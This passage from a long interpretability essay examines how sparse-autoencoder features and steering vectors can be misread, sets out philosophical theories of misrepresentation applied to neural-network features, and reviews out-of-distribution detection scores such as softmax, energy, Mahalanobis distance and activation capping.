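One safeguard is to replace the changed activation with the nearest mixture of natural A activations. Both changed Bs then become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the circuit classifies them as B again. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original result. But the safeguard seems too strict, because this point is the average of A1 and A2, and the circuit doesn't classify it as A. The safeguard also reverses the change to B2, which worked through unit 1, which A1 uses naturally.

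Their main correction is for methods that learn which directions to swap between inputs. It adds a penalty that pulls each changed activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended combination of properties. For example, if a swap should turn "raccoon at night" into "cat at night", the penalty pulls the result toward the average activation for real texts about cats at night.

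In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a simpler artificial task, training with the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The directions also worked better on classes not used to find them. But the method needs natural examples of each intended combination, and Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden routes.

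An ablation that has no effect can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues describe earlier work in which removing an important component left a network's behaviour unchanged because other routes could produce the same output. If ablating the "cat" feature doesn't change the answer, the network may still use that feature and have a backup for it.

### Why an SAE misreads steering vectors

A researcher might subtract the average activation for raccoon texts from the average for cat texts, then use an SAE to interpret the difference. A vector made this way can steer a model, but it is not an activation of the kind the SAE learned to read. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tested a steering vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they gave the SAE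 a vector of zeros. These four features were among the five most active for both:

| SAE feature | Steering vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The readouts come mostly from the SAE's biases. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along feature 4888's direction, whatever the text. The SAE cancels it with a bias of 86.20, which keeps the feature near zero. Activations from both groups of prompts contain this component, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes it from the steering vector, but the SAE still adds the bias. Making the steering vector as long as an ordinary activation doesn't restore the missing component.

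The SAE also can't represent negative amounts of a feature. Feature 14004 is more active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the steering vector points away from that feature's direction, and the SAE gives the feature a value of zero. Feature 3517 has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004. A vector of length 1 pointing directly away from 14004 therefore has a projection of +0.82 on 3517, which can activate 3517 even though it is rarely active on either group of prompts. The SAE can produce this false activation even if the model does not represent feature 3517's usual trigger.

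Mayne and colleagues suggest applying the SAE to each prompt's activation and then subtracting the feature values. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. They had not tested this method, and each difference relies on two SAE approximations, which could increase the error.

### What the weights can show

Some evidence about a feature comes from weights, without choosing texts or changing activations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares each feature's encoder direction with the model's input token vectors to suggest which tokens would activate the feature. It also compares the feature's decoder direction with the weights that produce the output to suggest which tokens the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, favours "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and other words about cold.

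This comparison could show whether the "cat" feature favours only "cat" or also "raccoon" and "fox". It uses no texts, so the result can't depend on an unrepresentative sample of them. However, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models favoured a clear group of related tokens, and that share depends on thresholds Liu and Deng chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input tokens and those in late layers mostly matched output tokens, so a feature in a middle layer may match neither clearly.

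Liu and Deng also compared decoder directions with the weights that the next layer's attention heads use to form queries and keys. Some features had little connection to particular words but strongly affected which positions a token attended to. A label such as "cat" would leave out this role even if it correctly described what triggers the feature.

Ablating features on real texts tested the predictions about output tokens. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, ablating a feature that favoured a clear group of tokens changed the top token's score more than ablating a comparable feature did. This confirms what features do when active, but it doesn't test the predictions about what activates them. The weights could therefore show that the network treats a feature as "cat" without explaining why the feature activates for a raccoon.

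### A sequence of tests for the raccoon

These methods can be combined to investigate the raccoon case. The results below are invented.

1. Collect descriptions of unnamed cats, raccoons and foxes from several sources, half of them without a cat flap. Suppose the feature activates on 90 percent of the cat texts, 40 percent of the raccoon texts and 2 percent of the fox texts, with or without the flap. If it had activated only when there was a flap, the flap would be the likely trigger. If it had activated for foxes as well, the label would probably be too narrow.

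2. Train new SAEs from different random weights, some of them with extra texts about raccoons. Suppose their cat features still activate for the same raccoons. If the extra texts had produced a separate raccoon feature and the cat feature had become inactive, the original SAE would be the likely source of the error.

3. Train a probe on texts that name the animals, then apply it to 100 of the raccoon texts that activate the feature. Suppose it classifies most of them as "cat", while the same procedure on an untrained network performs at chance. This suggests that the trained network's activations resemble those for cats. If the probe had answered "raccoon", the layer would contain a distinction that the feature misses.

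4. Read the model's answers to the same 100 texts. Suppose it answers "cat" to 70 and "raccoon" to 30. The error seems to reach the output in the 70 cases, but the feature may not be its cause.

5. Ablate the feature, and separately ablate other features with a similar strength. Suppose the number of "cat" answers falls from 70 to 20 without the feature, but only to 68 without one of the others. The network then probably uses the feature to answer "cat", especially if the changed activations remain close to natural ones. This would be strong evidence of a network error, although whether it counts as a misrepresentation depends on the standard of error. If nothing had changed, the next step would be to ablate related cat features together, in case one was acting as a backup.

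6. For the 30 texts with the right answer, check how the ablation in step 5 affected the probability of "raccoon". If it fell, the feature was helping the model to answer correctly, and "cat" is a poor label for its role in these texts. If it rose or stayed the same, replace each later layer's contribution with its contribution to a similar text about a cat. A switch to "cat" would suggest that the layer had been correcting the mistake, but the replacement could also have added evidence for "cat" from the other text. Ablating the layer's original contribution would help to separate these possibilities, since it adds nothing from a cat text. If the answer still changes to "cat", a later correction becomes the more likely explanation.

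## When a false activation counts as misrepresentation

Even if every test in the raccoon case suggests that the network is at fault, one could still describe the "cat" feature as a working detector of cats and raccoons. Calling the activation an error requires a standard for what the feature should represent, and measuring its activations doesn't provide that standard.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of brain activity, can be about something. Beliefs can be false, so a theory of what they are about has to allow for false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that much of the literature therefore concerns misrepresentation.

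### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a signal represents whatever reliably causes it. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, showed why this theory makes error impossible. Applied to the horse and the cow, his argument has five steps:

1. Horses reliably cause the signal.
2. Cows at night sometimes cause it too.
3. They also do so reliably, because the same cow in the same light would cause it again.
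4. The signal therefore correlates better with "horse or cow at night" than with either one alone.
5. If correlation determines what a signal represents, this signal represents "horse or cow at night", which is true of the cow.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because an "or" statement is a disjunction. It arises whenever researchers choose a label by how well it predicts activations. For example, a feature might activate for all the horses and all the cows at night, and nothing else, in a set of 1,000 photographs with 100 horses, 10 cows at night and 890 other things. The mutual information between a label and the activations measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0.42 bits for "horse" and 0.50 bits for "horse or cow at night", so researchers would choose the wider label. If another mimic also activated the feature, adding it to the label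 would raise the score in the same way.

Boghossian points out that a signal can also occur without its usual cause and without any error. Thinking about platypuses may make someone think of cows, but that person hasn't mistaken a platypus for a cow. Similarly, a text about saddles might activate a language model's horse feature by association. A theory of misrepresentation has to separate such cases from errors.

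### Dretske's appeal to learning and function

Fred Dretske, whose theory Fodor was criticising, first tried to solve the problem by separating learning from later use. During learning, a teacher ensures that only horses cause the signal, and this fixes its meaning. If a cow later causes the signal, the signal is false.

Fodor replied that people have no definite moment at which learning ends. Most trained networks do, because their weights stop changing, but his main objection still applies to them. A cow shown to the learner at night during training would also have caused the signal. If we count such possible cases along with the actual ones, training established a correlation with "horse or cow at night".

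Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the cow. Fodor rejects this answer because it makes meaning depend on the teacher's intentions, which the theory should also explain. Interpretability researchers don't have to explain human intentions, so they could accept the answer for a classifier's output, where people chose the labels. It doesn't help with most internal features, such as sink neurons, because nobody labelled the inputs that should activate them.

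Dretske later appealed to function. When a short circuit rings a doorbell, we still take the ring to mean that someone is at the door, because the bell's function is to indicate visitors. People give the bell its function, but Dretske looked for natural functions in biological needs (Feser 2010). Dretske's example is a marine bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these pull the bacterium toward magnetic north and so downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into that water.

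The bacterium's magnets misrepresent its surroundings if their function is to indicate water with little oxygen, but they are correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the bar magnet has changed that field. Dretske acknowledged that the bacterium's needs don't determine which function the magnets have.

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* describes how learning, in a process resembling network training, could give a signal its function. In Stich's summary, an internal state C already indicates some condition F. Learning then connects C to a movement M because C indicates F, and indicating F becomes C's function. For an image network, C might be the horse feature, F the presence of a horse and M the output "horse". In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith argues that this attempt to combine correlation and function fails.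 In the horse example, C also indicated "large animal without visible markings" throughout training, and learning could have connected C to M for that reason.

### Selected functions

Ruth Millikan bases functions on the history of selection instead of correlation. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood, unlike making a thumping sound, helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that a device can have a function it can't perform, for example because it developed in abnormal conditions. A diseased heart is still a heart because its function depends on this history, and a representation can be false for the same reason.

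Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at how the rest of the system uses it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Running up a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is nearby, so the first call means "leopard". It would mean this even if most such calls were false alarms. DeLancey explains in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that, for the same reason, the bacterium's magnets indicate the direction away from oxygen, because that is the direction it needs to swim.

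The main difficulty is that one history of selection can support several functions. A frog snaps at flies, but also at dark dots moving on a screen. Millikan's approach favours "food" as the content of the frog's signal, since catching food is what made the snapping useful. Karen Neander argued that the content should be closer to what the frog's visual system can detect, which is something small, dark and moving. The dots therefore fool the frog's visual system on Millikan's approach but not on Neander's. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to resolve this indeterminacy, and still counts it among the most serious objections to such theories.

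The two views also disagree about the horse feature. If training favoured the feature because later layers could use it to output "horse" correctly, on Millikan's view it misrepresents the cow at night. If the feature's function is to respond to a large outline without visible markings, it is correct about the cow, and the mistake occurs when later layers use it to output "horse".

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object that a system's history plays no causal role inside it. If two networks had identical weights, one through training and the other by chance, they would behave identically on every photograph, yet only the trained one could misrepresent a cow. This is a reason not to use selected functions to predict what a network will do, but a weaker reason not to use them to explain why the network has the feature.

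### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, published in 1987, is that the signal means "horse" because of what he calls asymmetric dependence. Cows at night cause the signal only because horses do, but horses would cause it even if cows didn't. This solution uses neither learning nor selection.

Boghossian restates this as a comparison between possible situations. The signal means "horse" if we can reach a situation in which only horses cause it with a smaller departure from reality than one in which only other things do. In a network, we can make the comparison by changing weights. The horse feature from the start had weights of 0.8 on outline, −0.6 on markings and 0 on darkness, with a bias of −2:

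| Change to the feature | Horse by day | Cow at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Darkness weight changed to −0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Outline weight changed to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Darkness weight changed to 0.3 and bias to −3.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

We can adjust the feature to stop responding to either animal while still responding to the other, so we compare the sizes of the two changes. If we treat the three weights and the bias as a point in four dimensions, the shortest move that removes only the response to the cow is about 0.08 long, and the shortest that removes only the response to the horse is about 0.28 long. The change for the cow is smaller, so by this measure the feature means "horse".

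This is only one way to measure a "smaller departure", and Fodor's theory doesn't specify a measure. The result also depends heavily on the horse's stronger readout, since reducing 1.4 to zero takes a larger change than reducing 0.6 to zero. By this measure, an artificial image that activated the feature more strongly than any real horse could turn out to be what the feature means.

Another objection is that a thought about cows seems to mean the light or sound that causes it, rather than cows. A cow can make someone think of cows only through light or sound, and the same light or sound would have that effect without a cow. The connection between cows and the thought therefore seems to depend on the connection between these stimuli and the thought. Fodor answered that, given suitable background beliefs, almost any stimulus can make someone think of a cow, so no definite set of stimuli could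 be the meaning. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) challenges his reasoning. His answer seems even weaker for an image classifier, where each feature is a fixed function of the pixels and so is activated by a definite set of pixel patterns.

Boghossian's own objection is that some things are impossible to tell apart. He imagines a substance that differs from water only in conditions no human could survive, such as those inside a black hole. The word "water" doesn't apply to this substance, yet anything that makes us call water "water" would make us call the substance "water" too. Image networks face a more ordinary version of this problem. If a photograph of a life-size model horse has exactly the same pixels as one of a real horse, no change to the weights can stop a feature from activating on the first while preserving its activation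 on the second. On Fodor's theory, the feature would then mean "horse or model horse".

Some philosophers doubt that any such theory can work. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that theories based on information or function can't single out meanings as precise as the ones we normally assume. For instance, the physical relations that connect a mental state to cows also connect it to temporal stages of cows.

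### How interpretability researchers replied

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the two speakers, John and Steve, warn that a common test for features can miss the right vector. To find a network's horse vector, for example, researchers often look for one that is active if and only if horses are involved. But if the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, its true horse vector will fail that test. It will seem to represent an odd mixture of things, and researchers may reject it. John suggests finding out what training optimised the vector to do, though he isn't sure this is the right solution.

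One commenter would judge the vector by the predictions it leads to. Someone who sees the shape in the dark and expects a flashlight to reveal a horse is wrong if it reveals a cow, but they would not be wrong if they had expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability. In that second case, "horse or cow at night" describes the signal well. Researchers could try this test with an image generator by asking it to brighten the dark photograph. If it draws a horse, and stops doing so when they ablate the feature, the feature led to a false prediction. The test doesn't work for a classifier that outputs only a label, because the label is its only prediction.

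Another commenter thinks past selection can't explain why the response to the cow is a malfunction. If none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against the response. Responding to this cow is a side effect of earlier successes, but so is responding to any horse that no ancestor ever saw. The commenter proposes looking at future selection instead. If a friend points out the cow's horns and the signal stops occurring for cows at night, the earlier response was a malfunction. If the signal persists because it is useful, it detects horses and cows at night.

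This test is clear, but it makes whether an activation is an error depend on what happens later. Two copies of a network could have identical activations for the same photograph, and only the copy that someone later retrains would have been wrong. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya avoid this by requiring that the system be able to discover its own error. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move or bite, and can notice when it does neither. A simple feed-forward network has no such expectations. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", they argue, it has correctly detected wrinkles and made no mistake from its own perspective.

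By that standard, an ordinary image classifier never misrepresents anything. It is harder to say whether language models do. They generate one token at a time, and their earlier output becomes part of their input, so they can produce a statement that contradicts an earlier one. We would need a separate test to tell whether a contradiction reflects the discovery of an error or only a plausible continuation of the text.

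A third commenter thinks the error is in the label. Researchers who correlate a feature with real horses have left out the category "looks like a horse", which includes the cow at night. Some evidence supports this view. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images that looked like nonsense and had to guess how a network had labelled them. They did much better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that such networks judge what things look like and cannot distinguish this from what they are.

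The wider label doesn't help with altered images that look like cows to people but activate the network's horse feature. Saying that these images "look like horses to the network" only restates that they activate the feature. If a label covers every activation by definition, no activation can show that it is wrong, and it can't be used to predict which images will activate the feature.

Other replies question whether single features have functions at all, since training selects whole networks. This is less of a problem for networks than for animals. Natural selection keeps or discards whole organisms, whereas training calculates a separate adjustment for each weight. When the horse feature is active on an input x, one step of simple gradient descent changes its direction d by

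Δd = −η × (∂L/∂f) × x

Here L is the network's error on that input, f is the feature's readout, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. If a stronger readout would have reduced the error, ∂L/∂f is negative and the step moves d toward x. Researchers who recorded this derivative throughout training would know on which inputs training had favoured a stronger readout. If the training data included no cows at night, the record would contain nothing about them.

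The objection still has some merit, because the derivative depends on every other weight. If another unit already subtracts evidence for "horse" in dark scenes, training may favour a horse feature that responds to cows at night, since the two units together give the right answer. In that network, responding to cows at night would be part of the feature's function.

### What an adversarial input reveals

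Even when an image has been altered to fool a network, whether the network misrepresents it depends on what the network detects. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a system called StopSignDetector, whose light blinks for photographs of stop signs. Its training shows only that it responds to some property S, which most of the positive examples had and most of the negative ones lacked. S may be too complicated for a person to grasp. If a faint pattern of pixels makes the light blink when there is no stop sign, the photograph may have S, in which case the system has detected S correctly and the attack has revealed what it was tracking.

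Cappelen and Dever present this as a consequence of a view they doubt, that we should treat the system's outputs only as evidence, without asking what they mean. They object that the outputs are reliable evidence only if S and stop signs also occur together in new cases, which success on the training examples doesn't guarantee. They point out that two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently, so the networks must be tracking different properties.

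In their own view, content depends on factors outside the network, such as the history that connects its outputs to things in the world. An output can then be about stop signs, and false, even if the network tracks S. This is plausible for a final output, because people chose the labels and act on the results. It is less clear what would connect an internal feature to one thing in the world when nobody chose a label for it.

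Buckner suggests that S could be an artefact, something that the method of processing produces when it meets certain inputs. This is a third possibility, since debates about adversarial examples usually treat S as either noise that the network memorised or a real property of the data. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact of the lens, but it still carries information about where the light came from. While living in Germany, Buckner got visual migraines only on one cycling route, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though they weren't a feature of it.

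Researchers could use an artefact like this if they knew how it arose. Buckner's example is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves overshoots next to a sudden jump in the signal it approximates. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there, so whether it misleads depends on what someone uses it to infer. Similarly, a fragile image feature might reliably indicate that a tumour is present but be misleading about its shape.

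Buckner recommends identifying artefacts by finding out which design choices produce them, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and testing whether acting on the feature changes anything in the world. In the migraine example, taking medicine would not change the forest. Agreement between similar networks would not rule out an artefact, since even the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues could share attacks.

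### The repeated word and the familiar name

The choice of standard matters a lot in the two language-model cases. In one, sink neurons that normally mark the first token activate for the last word in a long run. In the other, "known answer" features activate when someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and the model names one he did not write.

| Standard | Repeated word | Karpathy's name | Evidence needed |
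|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable causes | Correct | Correct | Correlations |
| What training selected the feature to detect | Probably correct | Depends on the stage of training | Training history |
| What the feature's users need to be true | Wrong if the word's identity matters | Wrong | Training history and downstream use |
| Asymmetric dependence | Unclear | Unclear | The effects of small changes to weights |
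| Resulting predictions | Wrong if unrelated text follows | Wrong about the paper | Downstream use |
| The system's own correction | Probably not an error | Open | Behaviour under correction |

The neurons respond correctly to the repeated word if training selected them to detect tokens that take in almost no information from other tokens, since a long run of the word produces such a token. In that case, "first token" is a bad label for the neurons.

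Under Millikan's approach, the question is instead what must be true for later layers to benefit from the neurons' signal. The very large vector gives attention heads a harmless place to direct their attention, but it also hides which word the token was. Losing that information does little harm at the opening token of a text, and may do little at a full stop. But the model needs it when a user has asked for "cat" to be repeated. The same activation could therefore be correct at a full stop and false in a run of repeated words. Nobody has traced how the extra attention sinks lead to unrelated text, so this conclusion is provisional.

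Asymmetric dependence doesn't help much here. Yona and colleagues silenced the neurons for repeated words and kept them active for the first token, but a similar rule could do the reverse, and neither change is obviously smaller.

For Karpathy's name, Millikan's approach gives a clearer result. The features stop the model from declining to answer, which helps only if it has the answer. Here it didn't, so the activation is false. Judging by predictions gives almost the same result, but it depends on the question. If the same features were active when someone asked which field Karpathy works in, and the model answered correctly, they would have misled the model about the paper but not the field.

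The history of training is more ambiguous. If chat training repurposed an existing signal in Claude, as it seems to have done in Gemma 2, then early training selected the features for detecting familiar names, and chat training later selected them for their effect on refusals. Their activation for Karpathy is correct by the first standard and wrong by the second, so someone who appeals to selected function has to say which stage counts. Comparing saved copies of the model from each stage could at least show when the features acquired their present effect.

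Retraining offers a more direct test. Researchers could train the model to decline questions about familiar people when it lacks the answer, then repeat the question about Karpathy. If the "known answer" features no longer activated, training would have corrected the features themselves, and their earlier activation would count as an error by the standard of future correction. If the features still activated but had a weaker effect on the "can't answer" features, training would have changed only how the model uses them. That result would be expected if the features had meant "familiar name" and had therefore been correct about Karpathy.

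## Detecting unusual inputs from a classifier's outputs and features

Detectors of unusual inputs are meant to reduce the harm from false activations by flagging the input before anyone relies on the result. A detector gives each input a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The most common kind leaves the trained classifier unchanged and computes the score from the classifier's outputs or from the activations in its last hidden layer.

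Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of ordinary inputs, then measure the share of unusual inputs it accepts. They call this share the FPR95, and lower is better. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 20 percent receives 10,000 ordinary photographs and 100 unusual ones. It flags about 80 unusual photographs and 500 ordinary ones.

### Four scores

Suppose a farm classifier has learned to recognise horses, sheep and pigs, but has never seen a cow. For each photograph it computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

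p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and a low value counts as a sign of an unusual input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this score as a baseline but warned that the probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence.

The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities. In its simplest form it is

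E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Energy tends to be lower for familiar inputs and higher for unfamiliar ones, as *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains. Some made-up logits show how the two scores differ:

| Photograph | Logits for horse, sheep, pig | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | (9, 3, 2) | 0.997 | −9.0 |
| Horse beside a sheep | (7, 7, 1) | 0.499 | −7.7 |
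| Sketch of a submarine | (2, −4, −5) | 0.997 | −2.0 |
| Cow at night | (8, 2, 1) | 0.997 | −8.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for the horse, the submarine and the cow. It would flag only the photograph of the horse beside a sheep, which is ordinary. Energy also depends on how large the logits are, so a threshold of −5 flags the submarine and accepts the horse beside a sheep, but like softmax, it also accepts the cow.

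Mahalanobis distance uses the last hidden layer. It measures how far an activation vector x is from the average vector μ_c of the nearest class, and counts a difference for less in directions where ordinary activations vary a lot:

D(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance of the training activations around their class averages. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, D is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance in that dimension. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes such a distance in every layer and combines the results. Later detectors typically use only the last hidden layer.

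In the earlier example with three dimensions (outline, markings and darkness), the half-hidden horse had the activation (4, 1, 0) and the cow at night had (4, 1, 6). The horse feature's readout was 0.6 for both. Suppose the average horse is at (5, 1, 0) and every variance is 1. The half-hidden horse then has a distance of 1, and the cow has a distance of 1 + 0 + 36 = 37. A detector that uses the whole vector can therefore separate two inputs that have the same horse readout.

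This works only if darkness was rare in training and the layer still represents it. If many of the training photographs had been taken at dusk, so that darkness had a variance of 36, the cow's distance would be 2. If the network had learned to ignore lighting, the third number would be missing and both distances would be 1.

The nearest-neighbour score, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), measures how far a new image's activation vector is from those of the training images. The detector stores the training images' vectors, rescaled to length 1, and flags the new image if the distance to the k-th closest stored vector is too large. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this score doesn't use class averages or assume that each class forms a single rounded cluster.

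### How activations change on unusual inputs

Three older findings help explain when these scores work. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs tend to approach a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. The trend appeared across eight data sets of images and text.

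This seems to happen because activations shrink. The weights in later layers respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs occupy. An unusual input's activations lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal, and the network's constant biases come to dominate the output. If the logits for the horse by day shrank to a tenth of their size, the highest probability would fall from 0.997 to 0.49 and the energy would rise from −9.0 to −1.6, so either score could flag the photograph.

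Kang and colleagues also used this tendency to make a network abstain on unusual inputs. They trained it on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift toward the average rewards will tend to abstain. Theirs abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier with the same option almost never abstained.

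Two of the exceptions to this tendency involve inputs that resemble mimics. In one, handwritten digits altered by an attack produced larger activations than unaltered digits, and outputs further from the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the activations with the network's weights. The other involved a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates toward the constant, but scattered noisy pixels produced larger activations and higher age estimates. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the network used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, activations shrink when an input lacks the patterns the network uses, and may grow when it contains close substitutes for them.

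*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the average activations of units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The averages were nearly the same for every unit on ordinary photographs, but a few units had much higher averages than the rest on photographs from unfamiliar categories, which could make the classifier overconfident.

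One way to improve detection is to cap every activation at a limit c, replacing h with min(h, c), before computing the logits. With c set at the 90th percentile of ordinary activations, the energy score's average FPR95 on four sets of unusual images fell from 58.4 to 31.4 percent. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 75.1 to 73.8 percent, and it can still use the original activations to label images that the detector accepts.

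Batch normalization partly explains the spikes. It rescales each unit using the unit's mean and variance in training, which are wrong for unusual images. When Sun and colleagues recalculated them from a batch of unusual images, the spikes disappeared. But they also found uneven activations in networks with two other kinds of normalization, where the cap helped too, so batch normalization can't be the only cause.

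The findings of Kang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues are compatible, because activations can shrink overall while a few units spike. Their ImageNet tests also differed, since Kang and colleagues used familiar categories in new styles, such as sketches, whereas Sun and colleagues used unfamiliar categories. Capping activations does not help detect a horse lookalike that activates the horse feature only as strongly as an ordinary horse does.

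In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU classifier makes its highest predicted probability approach 1. ReLU units replace negative values with zero, so the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each one its logits are a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by a growing factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the differences between logits keep growing, which drives the highest probability towards 1.

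For example, suppose two logits in that last region are 2α and α. The probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−α)), which is 73 percent at α = 1, 99.3 percent at α = 5 and above 99.99 percent at α = 10. The energy also falls as α grows, so the input looks more ordinary by both scores.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. In practice, the network's confidence depends on how someone chooses the unusual image. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of only 46 percent on smoothed random noise, as one would expect from the later work on shrinking activations. But when Hein and colleagues searched near each noise image for one that raised the confidence, the confidence reached 100 percent, even though the images they found looked nothing like digits.

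They then trained networks to have low confidence on noise and on the images near it that a search found to get the highest confidence. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on the images found by search from 100 to 11 percent. It did not improve detection of CIFAR-100 photographs, which look similar but belong to different categories. The AUROC was 0.856 before and 0.852 after.

### Unusual activations, uncertain labels and different sources

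Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to these scores can make them reliable, because none of them measures whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance measure whether the input's activations are unusual. Softmax measures whether the classifier is uncertain which of its labels applies, and Li and colleagues group energy with it. That description fits energy less well, since energy also reflects the size of the logits, but energy is still computed only from the logits.

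To find out how much the last hidden layer reveals about whether an image is unusual, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learns from unusual images as well as ordinary ones. They tested it on held-out images with four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unusual images from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear oracle might do better and an earlier layer might contain more information.

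Variation in irrelevant dimensions is a second source of error, because it can hide an unusual value in a relevant one. If the farm example had 500 more dimensions unrelated to cows or darkness, each of the 503 dimensions would add 1 on average to an ordinary horse's squared distance, for a total of about 503 with a standard deviation of 32. The cow at night would average about 537, with 37 from the first three dimensions and about 500 from the rest. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the AUROC for separating the two by distance is only about 0.78. The darkness dimension alone would separate them almost perfectly, but someone would have to know to check it.

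Li and colleagues measured how much such knowledge improves detection. They found the main directions of variation in the ordinary and unusual activations together, then kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and nearly closed the gap to the oracle in the two vision transformers. But the choice did not transfer between datasets. In ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar objects, made detection considerably worse on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs.

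Later results confirm that the main difficulty is knowing where to look. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to known sets of unusual images, then tested them on new images from the same sets and on a set they had left out. The table gives average AUROCs for 11 networks trained on ImageNet and 6 trained on CIFAR-100:

| Detector | ImageNet, same sets | ImageNet, new set | CIFAR-100, same sets | CIFAR-100, new set |
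|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, nothing fitted | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Linear, using 13 summaries of the distances to the classes | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Linear, using all activations | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The last row resembles the oracle test. An AUROC of 0.99 suggests that activations in the last hidden layer usually differ between ordinary and unusual images. But some of that difference may come from how people collected each set rather than from what the images show. Most of the advantage disappears on a new set, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted detector does worse than the fixed formula.

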